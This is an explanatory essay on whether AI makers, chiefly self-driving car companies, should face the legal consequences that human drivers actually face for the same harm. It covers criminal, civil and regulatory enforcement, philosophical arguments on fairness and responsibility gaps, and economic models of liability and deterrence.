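# Should AI Answer for Harm as People Do? Liability for AI and the Enforcement Record for Human Harms

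## What it means to judge AI harm by the human record

Liability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must pay, and who may face punishment, when an AI system injures someone. People have long caused the same injuries, so a body of law already deals with them. The law on the books consists of the duties and penalties that statutes and court decisions set out. The human enforcement record is what actually happens to people who cause a given kind of harm: the charges, sentences, fines, licence suspensions and payments to victims. The two differ greatly on the roads, where most drivers who kill a pedestrian never face a serious criminal charge. Anyone who wants AI to answer for harm "as people do" therefore has to say which one they mean.

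Road deaths are the clearest test case because software and people now drive on the same streets under the same traffic code, and there is a fair amount of data on both.

### One death, told twice

In a hypothetical case, a man driving home through a city at dusk glances at his phone and misses a red light. His car hits a woman in a marked crosswalk and kills her. He is sober, licensed and insured, and he stays at the scene. In a second version, the speed, the crosswalk and the death are the same, but nobody sits in the driver's seat, and the software that drives the car misreads the signal.

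Such a death can lead to four kinds of consequences: a criminal charge, a traffic ticket or action against a licence, a civil claim for money, and action by a safety regulator.

A prosecutor decides whether to charge the man with a crime. Running the light was plainly careless, but in most American states a serious homicide charge against a sober driver requires proof of gross negligence or recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt. A glance at a phone may or may not be enough, and many cases end with a lesser charge or none. Some drivers do face serious charges. Chen (2026), in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*, reported a manslaughter charge against a driver whose car killed the victim in her own home.

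A ticket is much easier to write. The officer has to show that the car entered the crossing on red, but doesn't have to prove the driver's state of mind. The fine usually reflects the violation and not the death, though the state's motor vehicle department may also suspend the driver's licence. The case can still fail, because the officer seldom saw the light change and the person best placed to contradict the driver is dead.

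The woman's family can bring a civil claim, which mostly means dealing with the driver's insurer. The claim rests on negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. The family must show on the balance of probabilities, a far lower standard than in a criminal case, that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he breached it and that the breach caused her death. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) note in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, an English text, that the duty is rarely disputed. In the United States, running the red light largely proves the breach, because a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse automatically counts as negligent, a doctrine called negligence per se. The safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen explain the doctrine and build an example on a similar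 red light in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024).

The amount the family collects depends on the pedestrian's conduct as well as the driver's. Suppose she stepped out before the walk signal, and a jury puts the loss at $1 million and her share of the fault at 30 per cent. Under comparative negligence, the award falls by that share, to $700,000. If her share were 60 per cent, the family would still collect $400,000 in a state with the "pure" form of the rule, but nothing in a state with the "modified" form that Koopman and Widen describe, which bars anyone who bears half the blame or more. A few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault on her part ends the claim. And if the driver has a small policy and no savings, much of the award will go unpaid.

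Practice can also go against the driver. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, a book chapter, quotes a 1984 report by the New South Wales Law Reform Commission on how courts across the common-law world had stretched the fault requirement in motor cases until it had "lost a great deal of [its] original meaning". Judges found negligence in lapses that ordinary reasonable drivers commit all the time. The enforcement record for a single crash can therefore be more lenient than the written law in criminal court and stricter in civil court.

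Almost no regulatory action is available against a human driver. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) explains that in the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers. NHTSA may look for a defect in the man's car, and it is also investigating the Texas crash, but no agency can issue a recall to correct a driver's habits.

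### The same crash without a driver

The software version of the story depends first on whether the software assists a driver or replaces one. With driver assistance, software steers and brakes, but a person must supervise and remains the legal driver. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a given area or kind of weather, and nobody has to watch the road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses the engineers' label for such systems, Level 4.

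If the car had only driver assistance, prosecutors can charge the driver, as they would in an ordinary crash. Route Fifty's *Who's Responsible if a Tesla on Autopilot Kills Someone?* (2022) describes the first American felony prosecution over a fatal crash involving such a system. A Tesla on Autopilot left a California freeway, ran a red light and killed two people in another car, and Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the man behind the wheel. The manufacturer can also face civil claims. According to Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, Tesla settled one in 2026 over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023. Responsibility is harder to assign when a crash happens as control passes from the software to a person. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, by Widen and Koopman, proposes fixed rules for when responsibility passes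 to that person.

When nobody is in the driver's seat, a criminal case has no obvious defendant. A court cannot imprison software. An American prosecutor can charge a company, but would generally have to tie the crime to what its employees did or knew, and a misread traffic signal may not be any one person's doing. In 2016 NHTSA suggested that the system itself should count as the driver under state traffic law, as the ABA Journal reported. That would still leave nobody to punish. The best-known American death came in 2018, when an Uber test car under computer control, with a safety driver aboard, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* starts from that decision. The county attorney's office gave no reasons, as The Next Web (2019)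 pointed out, so the decision is weak evidence of how a prosecutor would treat the invented case. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (2023) compares the criminal rules that Singapore, France and the United Kingdom have each developed for automated vehicles.

In California a moving violation had to go to a licensed person, so when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno in 2025, the officers had no one to cite. Since July 2026, police can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times article. The statute, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, specifies no fine. Under it, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer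 can contest the violation. Any real penalty would come through the company's permit. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit a company's fleet size, operating area and speed.

The family can still bring a civil claim for negligence, but must now show that a company was careless in how it designed, tested or deployed its software. The usual alternative is product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Lawyers often describe it as a form of strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, but the family must still prove a defect. For a flawed design, many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. Answering that takes engineers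 and internal documents, whereas the case against a human driver could rest on testimony that he ran a red light. To keep that simpler route open, Koopman and Widen propose that courts treat the software as a "computer driver", judge its conduct by the care expected of a human driver, and hold the manufacturer responsible. Running the red light would then count against the software much as it counts against the man. The family's other worry, that the defendant has no money, mostly disappears when the defendant is a large company.

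Regulators have far more power over driverless software than over a human driver. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several of them drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. California went further in October 2023, when the DMV withdrew the robotaxi company Cruise's permit after a series of incidents, including one in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Within days, according to Brookings, Cruise had stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Suspending a motorist's license, by contrast, takes only one person off the road. The complaint that driverless cars "get away with it" can therefore be only partly true, since a car can avoid a ticket for a crash that leads the state to withdraw its company's permit.

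### Safer per mile, punished more per harm

Public argument about self-driving cars mostly concerns how often they cause harm compared with human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) starts from the standard "everyone agrees" on, that the cars must perform better than a human driver. This is a safety baseline, which compares the harm AI and people cause per mile or per task. The enforcement record is relevant to a different comparison, of the legal consequences that follow each harm.

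Self-driving software currently has a much better safety record than human drivers, at least at Waymo, the one company that publishes its mileage. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Teoh and colleagues used an independent method and also found that Waymo had a lower crash rate, though by a smaller margin. They read the incident reports that companies must file with NHTSA, judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to police, and compared those with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places and years, from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

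Neither result measures what happens after a crash. Waymo's tally includes crashes regardless of fault, but prosecutors and civil juries mostly argue about fault. Comparing crash rates can also give a very different result from comparing the consequences of each crash. Over 100 million miles, Waymo's rates imply about 21 serious crashes for human drivers and one for the software. Suppose, with invented sums, that each human crash costs the driver and insurer $50,000 on average and each software crash costs the maker $500,000. The maker then pays ten times as much per crash, but its total bill is still less than half that of the drivers and insurers, $500,000 against $1.05 million.

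Missing data distort both comparisons. Teoh and colleagues note that about a third of injury crashes among human drivers go unreported to police. Leaving them out makes human drivers look safer than they are. It also makes the law look stricter than it is, because unreported crashes rarely lead to a ticket or a charge. The problem is much smaller for deaths, which seldom go unreported.

People confuse comparing an AI's overall record with that of human drivers and comparing its conduct in a particular crash with that of a careful driver. In January 2026 a Waymo car braked hard but struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company presented the crash as a demonstration of its safety benefit, saying a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) finds the claim almost certainly true, but observes that a careful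 driver would have slowed for the double-parked cars and the crossing guard before any child appeared. A better average record does not settle whether the car was at fault for failing to do so. As Koopman and Widen write of the law, saving a thousand lives earns nobody "a coupon for one free homicide". A good record may reduce a sentence, but guilt depends on the facts of the particular crash.

The reverse mistake is to judge the technology by a death. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a blog post from December 2025, pairs a neurosurgeon's plea to expand robotaxis quickly as a public health measure with a book author's complaint that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. Both arguments are about whether the cars should be on the road, and a legislature could accept either without knowing what a maker owes the family of a woman killed by one of its cars.

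### Match, exceed or ignore

There are three broad positions on how much the human enforcement record should count when lawmakers set the consequences for AI.

- **Match:** AI makers should face the consequences that people actually face for the same harm. The victim's loss is the same either way, so a heavier bill for software would penalise what may well be the safer driver.
- **Exceed:** AI makers should face heavier consequences than people do. A company can study an error and correct it in every car at once, as no motorist can, and so has a weaker claim to the leniency that individuals receive for a momentary lapse.
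- **Ignore:** Lawmakers should set the consequences without regard to the human record. Liability exists to compensate victims and prevent harm, and a record that reflects prosecutors' caseloads and drivers' insurance limits is a poor guide to either.

The popular formula that AI should meet "the same standard as a human driver" leaves open which of them is meant. Koopman and Widen use nearly those words, and they want to carry over the duty: software should obey the traffic code and drive with ordinary care, and the manufacturer should answer when it does not. A state could adopt that rule and enforce it after every crash while its prosecutors went on declining to charge careless motorists. The duties would then be the same, but the consequences for AI would exceed those for people. One can also take different positions in different channels, wanting the woman's family to collect from a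 robotaxi company exactly what it would have collected from the man with the phone, but wanting regulators to be stricter with a fleet of several thousand cars than with one licensed driver.

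## Is it fair to hold AI to a rule that people escape?

The case for matching AI's consequences to the human enforcement record is an argument about fairness, in three steps:

1. Like harms deserve like treatment.
2. Prosecutors and courts rarely punish people who kill a pedestrian through careless driving.
3. Punishing an AI maker for the same kind of death is therefore unequal, and unfair to the maker.

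The first step is a version of an old principle, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, that we must treat two cases the same way if they are relevantly alike. But two cases can involve the same harm and still differ in relevant ways. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure and a driver who is racing a friend may each kill a pedestrian, but courts would not give them the same sentence. For punishment, the premise must therefore be about similar wrongs, which depend partly on what the person knew and chose. A defender of matching must then show that a company whose software ran a red light did the same wrong as a man who ran one while looking at his phone.

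Compensation depends more on the harm, and less on equal treatment, than punishment does. It falls under corrective justice, which concerns only the wrongdoer and the victim and requires whoever wrongfully caused a loss to make it good. In the encyclopedia's example, a thief has to return a stolen computer even if its owner was richer than she deserved to be. Likewise, the family of a woman killed in a crosswalk is owed no less because other families collected little from drivers with small insurance policies, since those drivers still owed the rest. The fairness argument is therefore about punishment, meaning criminal charges, fines, and action against a permit that goes beyond what safety requires.

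### When others get away with it

In 1974 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from noncomparative justice. In comparative justice, what a person is due depends on what others can claim, as when people divide a pie. In noncomparative justice, it depends only on facts about that person. The two can conflict, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy where several candidates equally deserve an honour but there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring some is unfair to the rest, but honouring nobody gives every candidate less than he deserves. Feinberg found some of the purest noncomparative cases in punishment, since jailing an innocent man wrongs him even if the guilty man is jailed too.

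Philosophers have debated the fairness of punishing only some of the guilty mostly in relation to the death penalty, which American courts impose on a small fraction of murderers. In *The Ultimate Punishment*, the legal scholar Ernest van den Haag (1986) defended the death penalty even when it is applied unequally. "Guilt is personal," he wrote, and a murderer who deserves execution deserves it no less because others escaped. He accepted that, on this view, choosing by lottery which of the guilty to execute, or executing only those who were black, would do no injustice to the people executed, though he granted that such discrimination would be unconstitutional. He proposed to address unequal punishment by punishing more of those who escape. By the same reasoning, fining a robotaxi company that deserves it does the company no injustice, even if careless motorists who deserved fines never paid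 them.

Van den Haag had held this view since the 1970s, and the philosopher Stephen Nathanson had already answered him in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985). Nathanson argued that arbitrary selection can make even a deserved punishment unjust. Stichter (2014), in *The Structure of Death Penalty Arguments*, recounts Nathanson's example of three students who are caught plagiarising and a teacher who punishes only one of them. Nathanson thinks the teacher has wronged that student, and should have punished nobody if punishing all three was impossible.

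Nathanson separately argued that when a legal system is erratic in choosing whom to punish, observers lose confidence that the people it chooses deserve the penalty at all. He accused van den Haag of neglecting this argument, which also applies to companies. If a prosecutor has passed over a hundred careless motorists and then charges one software maker, observers can reasonably suspect that publicity influenced the choice more than guilt did.

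The plagiarism argument carries over less well. Supporters of the death penalty pointed out that all punishment is somewhat arbitrary, so Nathanson's reasoning seemed to require abolishing all of it. He replied that arbitrariness is an especially strong objection to execution, which is far more severe than any other penalty and appears unnecessary for public safety. A corporate fine is much less severe and may well be necessary. Stichter adds that a milder penalty would not remove the inequality, because the same courts would impose it just as unevenly. A consistent reformer might have to keep reducing penalties until none remained.

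Avraham and Statman (2013), in *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, take a position between the two. They imagine two offenders, Adam and Eve, who have identical records when only one prison cell is free. If the judge tosses a coin and Adam loses, he is unlucky but suffers no injustice. If the judge picks Adam out of racial prejudice, the sentence expresses disrespect and loses its justification, even though he deserved it. They draw the same distinction between random police patrols, which give every offender an equal chance of arrest, and racial profiling. Hurka (2014) gives equality more weight because he thinks what people deserve is partly comparative, but he too finds discrimination a stronger objection than arbitrariness.

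A state that punished software makers and excused motorists would be singling out a group rather than choosing at random. It would resemble police who ticket speeders in yellow cars and ignore the rest, an example from the Death Penalty Information Center. Van den Haag saw no injustice even in the most extreme case, a lawful penalty that courts never impose on anyone else equally guilty. The philosopher Hugo Adam Bedau challenged him on this in *Justice in Punishment and Assumption of Risks* (1987).

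Companies, however, have weak grounds to complain of disrespect. Avraham and Statman mainly have in mind people whom officials treat as less than fully human, and a corporation is not a human being. Their nearest example is a mayor who closes one shop for breaking environmental rules but leaves equally guilty shops open. The closure is wrongful if the mayor acted because of the owner's race or a personal feud. A prosecutor who charged a robotaxi company out of dislike for technology firms would be open to the same objection. A legislature that set heavier penalties for fleets because of how they cause harm would not. The fairness complaint therefore depends on whether the differences between a company and a driver are relevant to the danger or the blame, or are as irrelevant as a car's colour is to the danger of speeding.

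Even someone who accepts the complaint has to decide what it would mean to match AI's liability to people's. Avraham and Statman reject the rule that no offender may be punished more than the most leniently treated one, because one lenient sentence would then limit every later sentence. Many drivers who kill receive no punishment, so that rule would make AI makers immune. A defender of matching could use the average instead. Suppose that of 100 careless drivers who kill, ten pay a fine of $50,000 and ninety pay nothing. The average is $5,000, and charging a company that amount for each death would equalise the totals. But each driver faced the uncertainty of paying either $50,000 or nothing, while a company with a hundred such crashes would face a nearly predictable bill.

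### Which law is society's standard?

The fairness argument also assumes that the way officials treat drivers is the standard society has chosen. In his 1910 essay "Law in Books and Law in Action", the American jurist Roscoe Pound distinguished the law as written from the rules that actually govern people. He compared lawyers to Tom Sawyer, who insisted on tunnelling to a prisoner with a knife because the adventure books required it, then switched to a pickaxe and called it a knife.

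Some of Pound's examples support the case for matching. He described juries as a powerful corrective to written rules because they can bring a verdict into line with the community's moral sense. He also observed that legislatures pass some laws to please voters, without intending anyone to enforce them. If the statutes on killing by careless driving are like that, leniency is the real rule, and a prosecutor who seriously enforced them against a company would hold it to a standard that nobody else has to meet.

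Other examples count against treating common practice as society's standard. In Pound's day, the law in the textbooks protected suspects from interrogation before trial, but police bullied, starved and even tortured ordinary suspects until they confessed. They never did this to a rich man suspected of breaking antitrust law. Nobody would call that practice society's standard merely because it was common. Pound also noted that juries went beyond the written rules to find against industrial employers, because people felt that a large business should bear the harm its work did to its employees. Anyone who takes practice as the standard for AI makers should therefore look at how companies are treated, as well as motorists.

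Past enforcement practice has some moral weight because people form expectations based on it. A motorist could fairly object to being the first person in decades to be charged for a common lapse, but the maker of an automated driving system has no such history to rely on.

How far the leniency should extend depends on the reason for it. The reason may be mercy, if a juror thinks that anyone might glance away for a second and that the driver will always live with the death. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people demand justice but beg for charity or forgiveness. Mercy is similar, so showing it to one defendant doesn't entitle another to it. A company also can't feel guilt as a driver can, although its engineers can.

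Or people may escape the rule because proof is hard to get. A prosecutor who cannot show what the driver saw has a good reason to drop the case. A driverless car's sensors and logs may well record both the signal and the software's response to it. Where they do, that reason mostly disappears, though it can still be difficult to prove what managers knew about a fault beforehand.

AI makers have a better claim to leniency if people receive it because the risk is shared. Nearly everyone travels by road and accepts some danger in return. Van den Haag remarked that people do not give up trucking or construction although both kill bystanders, and writers on the death penalty have made the same point about higher speed limits. In *Functions of Judge and Jury in Negligence Cases*, the law professor Fleming James (1949) saw good reason to believe that much of accident law was moving from individual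 blame towards a form of social insurance. If society regards road deaths largely as a loss to spread among everyone, a maker whose cars crash no more often than people do can fairly ask for the same freedom from blame. But insurance exists to pay victims, so the maker would still have to compensate them even if it escaped punishment.

Leniency may also simply be a failure. Stichter discusses studies suggesting that American courts punish the killers of white victims more severely than other killers. Supporters of the death penalty reply that if courts undervalue the other victims, they should punish those victims' killers more. Similarly, if officials excuse careless drivers because they identify with motorists rather than pedestrians, excusing software makers too would extend the wrong to more victims. All four causes probably contribute to the record of leniency toward people, but only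 shared risk gives a company a strong claim to be treated as drivers are.

### How a company differs from a driver

Profit is a good reason to make a robotaxi company pay for the harm it causes, but a weaker reason to call the company guilty. People who would hold companies to a stricter standard than drivers often start by arguing that the company earns revenue from the miles that put pedestrians at risk, and it seems fair that whoever takes the profit should bear the cost. But taxi and delivery drivers also drive for money, and commuters gain from driving too.

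Planning bears more directly on guilt. The man with the phone had only a second or two to go wrong. A company's staff decide months ahead how the software should approach a crosswalk, with time to test it and ask for advice. The reply is that anyone who plans for millions of miles knows that some people will die, as a highway authority does when it sets a speed limit, and that this statistical knowledge is different from indifference to a particular person. Treating it as guilt would also make a company that measures its risks look worse than one that never checked. Planning should count against a company when it knew of a specific danger that it could reasonably have removed.

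A company also chooses when to put its cars on the road, while many people have to drive to work. Van den Haag argued that an offender who knows the penalty volunteers to risk it, which fits a company with a legal department better than it fits most criminals. But he conceded that announcing a penalty in advance justifies it only if the threat itself was warranted. Delaying the cars' release also harms people if the software would have driven more safely than the people it replaced.

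A flaw in shared software is also present in every car that runs it, while a motorist's bad habit endangers only the people near one car. One could argue that the law already accounts for this, since a flaw that kills ten people leads to ten claims, and a further penalty for scale would count the deaths twice. That seems right for harm done before anyone could have found the flaw. But once a crash has revealed it, keeping the other cars in service is a new decision, made with a known risk, of a kind that few motorists ever make.

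A company that employs drivers may be a better comparison for a robotaxi company than a lone motorist is. When a delivery company's employee runs a red light at work and kills someone, the company generally has to pay for the employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, but it doesn't usually face a homicide charge. Applying the same rule to a robotaxi company would be equal treatment, though the company would still carry a heavier burden than most private drivers do.

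### Whether anyone deserves the blame

All of this assumes that somebody at the company is at fault. Van den Haag's argument covers only the guilty, and he agreed that punishing the innocent is unjust by definition. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". On his account, people are responsible for a machine when they can control it and predict what it will do, but the makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict its behaviour. The machine is also not a moral agent, so for some harms there is nobody to hold responsible. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the blame for an atrocity the machine chose to commit could not fairly fall on the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

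John Danaher described a related problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Many people want a wrongdoer to suffer for a serious harm, and paying the victim's family does not satisfy that wish. If a robot kills someone and no person is culpable, nobody deserves the punishment people want. Danaher feared that the public would then scapegoat someone, perhaps an engineer or an executive, or lose trust in the law. He also thought this gap might give people a reason to rethink retribution.

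Critics deny that the responsibility gap exists, or that it is as wide as these writers suppose. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people remain responsible for automated cars because they supervise the cars, set their goals and can update or stop them. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), objected that the idea depends on too narrow a notion of responsibility. Even when no employee foresaw a particular failure, people can demand an explanation from the company, sanction it or make it change its product. A simpler objection is that people choose to release a machine they cannot fully predict, and can answer for that choice as they would for letting a dangerous animal loose.

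The objection is strongest when the maker knew roughly what could go wrong. It is weaker for a rare failure that competent testing would have missed, where a court could order compensation without blaming anyone. People can also cause harm without being to blame, as when a driver kills someone during an unforeseeable seizure. Danaher's worry about retribution seems less new given the human enforcement record, because many bereaved families already see no serious punishment, though they at least have a person to blame. Some of the discomfort with software may come from unfamiliarity. Schneier on Security notes that people treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a human, and expects this to change as AI accidents become more familiar.

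## How weak enforcement against people changes incentives for AI makers

Law and economics, the field that judges legal rules by how they change behaviour, starts from what each side expects to pay. Driverless cars compete with human drivers, who pay for only part of the harm they cause. Even if software makers have no right to the same leniency, they may lose customers because of it. A rule that makes them pay for all the harm their software causes could therefore keep people in the more dangerous human-driven cars.

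### The chance of having to pay

Expected liability is the chance of being held liable multiplied by the payment. A company with a one-in-four chance of having to pay $1 million has an expected liability of $250,000, roughly the average it would pay each time if it took the same risk many times.

*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) shows why a low chance of being held liable weakens a firm's incentive to be careful. In its example, a firm's operations carry a 1 per cent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. Changing them would limit the damage to $5 million. The expected harm would fall from $60,000 to $50,000, so the change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. A firm that always pays for its leaks would save the same $10,000 in expected liability, so it would make the change whenever it is worth making. But if the firm has only a 25 per cent chance of being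 held liable, the change reduces its expected liability from $15,000 to $12,500, and it will refuse any change that costs more than $2,500.

The standard remedy is to raise the payment to make up for the cases in which injurers escape liability. If the harm is H and the chance of liability is P, the injurer should pay H/P. The firm in the example would pay four times the damage and would again save $10,000 by improving. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, meaning sums beyond the victim's loss, only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) adds that very large awards based only on moral outrage can deter too much and raise prices.

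Sensor logs shrink this multiplier for AI. A motorist can leave the scene, but a driverless car makes a full 3-D recording of the crash, as the robocar writer Brad Templeton notes. Suppose motorists pay the compensation they owe in 40 per cent of cases and robotaxi companies in 95 per cent. The multipliers are then 2.5 and about 1.05, so for a $100,000 injury, a motorist who is caught should pay $250,000 and a company about $105,000. On these assumptions, deterrence theory implies that the human driver should pay more per proven crash, the reverse of the "exceed" position.

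That conclusion assumes that the victim can get the recording from the company and, where the law requires it, prove a defect. The multiplier also has little effect on a motorist who has no money.

Craswell argues mainly that a multiplier is often unnecessary, because careful conduct usually lowers the chance of liability as well as the harm. If the firm's chance of being held liable drops from 25 to 10 per cent once it changes its operations, its expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and it saves the full $10,000 without a multiplier. A robotaxi company that can use its logs to show good engineering may be in a similar position.

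American courts don't apply the formula consistently. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (Sharkey, 2013) reports that the US Supreme Court has almost entirely rejected deterrence as the basis for punitive damages in favor of retribution, although states keep some freedom to choose. Jurors also struggle with the arithmetic. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave such formulas to 353 people eligible for jury service. Few reached the right figure, and many abandoned the formula when a lawyer or a news report suggested another number.

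### When the safer car costs more

All the figures in this example are invented. Human driving causes 10 cents of harm a mile, and drivers pay 40 per cent of it, or 4 cents. Self-driving software causes 5 cents of harm a mile, and its maker pays all of it. The two kinds of car cost the same to run, and travellers choose whichever is cheaper once the price includes liability.

| Rule | Driver pays per mile | Maker pays per mile | Software's cost advantage | Maker's saving from preventing 1 cent of harm |
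|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the maker pays in full | 4 cents | 5 cents | −1 cent | 1 cent |
| Both pay 40 per cent | 4 cents | 2 cents | 2 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Both pay in full | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents | 1 cent |
| The maker pays in full and receives a 6-cent subsidy | 4 cents | −1 cent | 5 cents | 1 cent |

When only the maker pays in full for harm, the software costs a cent more than human drivers even though it causes half as much harm. It would have to be 60 per cent safer than human drivers to cost the same.

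Matching AI liability to the human record makes the software cheaper, but weakens the maker's reason to improve it. Suppose an upgrade would cost 0.6 cents a mile and prevent 1 cent of harm. A maker that pays for all the harm would install it, but one that pays for 40 per cent would save only 0.4 cents and leave it out. Matching also gives travellers too little reason to switch to driverless cars. If these cars cost 3 cents a mile more to run but prevented 5 cents of harm, switching would be worthwhile. But their liability costs would be only 2 cents lower, so travellers would stay with human drivers.

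Both incentives are right when drivers and AI makers each pay in full for the harm they cause, but that would require collecting far more from motorists than the law now does. The subsidy produces the same incentives without charging motorists more. It equals the 6 cents of harm per mile that drivers cause and do not pay for, so software regains its true 5-cent advantage. Because the maker receives the same subsidy however many crashes it has, it still saves a full cent for every cent of harm it prevents.

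The subsidy works only for miles that replace human driving. If a low fare leads someone to take a robotaxi instead of a bus, or to make a trip that would not otherwise have happened, taxpayers pay 6 cents to add 5 cents of harm. Officials would also have to estimate how much of the harm motorists cause goes unpaid, and cut the subsidy if enforcement against motorists improved.

The conflict between adoption and improvement illustrates what economists call the theory of the second best, which holds that when one flaw in a system can't be fixed, fixing another can make the whole worse. Here the unfixed flaw is that motorists pay too little for the harm they cause. Charging the maker in full would be right if everyone paid in full, but since motorists don't, it pushes travellers back to the more dangerous cars. Law professor Ryan Abbott's proposal to judge safer-than-human software by negligence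 rather than strict liability partly addresses this problem.

The theory does not imply that lawmakers should copy the error, and in this example exact matching is not the best rule even without a subsidy. Any share below 80 per cent makes the software cheaper than a human driver. A maker that paid 70 per cent would owe 3.5 cents a mile, less than the driver's 4, and would save 0.7 cents in liability by installing the 0.6-cent upgrade.

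For the safest fleets the conflict may already have disappeared. If harm falls in proportion to crashes, the 68 per cent lower crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo would reduce the software's harm to 3.2 cents a mile. By Waymo's own figures, its rate of serious crashes is about a twentieth of the human rate, which would reduce the harm to half a cent. Courts could then charge the company almost eight times the harm before its liability cost reached the driver's 4 cents. Full liability is a bigger obstacle for a newer company whose software is, say, 30 per cent safer than people, because it would owe 7 cents a mile.

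*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) describes makers' concerns about liability as justified and as one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment. Waymo's mileage suggests that a rich company can operate despite the risk, but does not show how many smaller companies the risk has kept out.

### What the formal models find

The three main economic models of liability for autonomous machines leave out the choice between software and a human driver who escapes part of his liability. They are more useful for working out how a maker should pay.

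*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell 2019, published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 2020) assumes that every car is autonomous and every crash involves two of them. It also assumes that makers compete, so prices just cover their costs, that buyers know how safe each car is, and that makers can charge buyers by the mile. Under these assumptions, strict liability for makers leads to the same safety and mileage as no liability.

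Suppose a crash costs each of two car owners $25,000, or $50,000 in total. A safety upgrade costs $1,000 and prevents 0.025 crashes on average, which is worth $1,250 to society. With no liability, an owner counts only his own losses, so he expects the upgrade to save him $625 and turns it down. If each maker must instead pay for the other owner's losses, it recovers those payments through a mileage fee, which the upgrade would cut by $625. But the owner no longer counts his own losses, because the other maker covers them, so the upgrade still saves him only $625 and he still turns it down.

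Shavell's solution is for the maker to pay its $25,000 to the state. The owner then bears his own loss as well as the fee, so the upgrade saves him the full $1,250 and he buys it. He also travels the right amount, because an extra 1,000 miles that cause $750 of expected harm would cost him the full $750, rather than the $375 he would bear under ordinary strict liability. A fault rule for harm to the other car would lead makers to build safe enough cars, but people would travel too much in them. Courts would also have to decide questions such as whether sensors should detect black ice.

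One drawback is that victims get nothing from the maker. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves against their own losses more cheaply than lawsuits can compensate them. Both owners in a crash would also gain by hiding it from the state, so he would require electronic systems to report it.

Shavell's result does not apply to the woman in the crosswalk. When two cars collide, each owner is both a payer and a recipient, and the two roles cancel out. A pedestrian pays nothing to the car's owner, so nothing offsets the maker's payment to her family, and safer software would reduce that cost. Without liability, a buyer who cared only about his own losses would have no financial reason to pay for her safety. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it, as long as a careless victim cannot collect.

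Talley's preliminary draft *Automatorts* (2019) considers self-driving cars that encounter pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. A human driver can take care in any situation, though doing so takes effort. Talley assumes that software avoids every accident in the situations its designers anticipated and doesn't help in any others, and admits that this assumption is stark. The designer chooses how many situations to cover, and each additional one costs more than the last.

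If victims always bear the loss, the maker designs the software to handle no situations. If the maker always pays, victims have no financial reason to take care, and the maker spends too much to compensate for their carelessness. Two rules can give both sides the right incentives: negligence applied to the design, or strict liability with a defence when the victim was careless. Under either rule, damages may need to exceed the victim's loss to reflect what people spend on protecting themselves where the software fails. In the basic model, victims know that a car is driving itself, how good its software is, and whether it can handle the situation.

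Talley also expects strict liability to discourage people from adopting driverless cars, though the draft does not model that choice. This is because, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a driver who takes proper care pays nothing under negligence law for the accidents that still happen, while a strictly liable maker pays for those too. Driverless cars could therefore carry higher liability costs than human drivers even if courts enforced negligence law perfectly. Better enforcement would narrow the gap in the worked example but would not close it while makers and drivers faced different rules.

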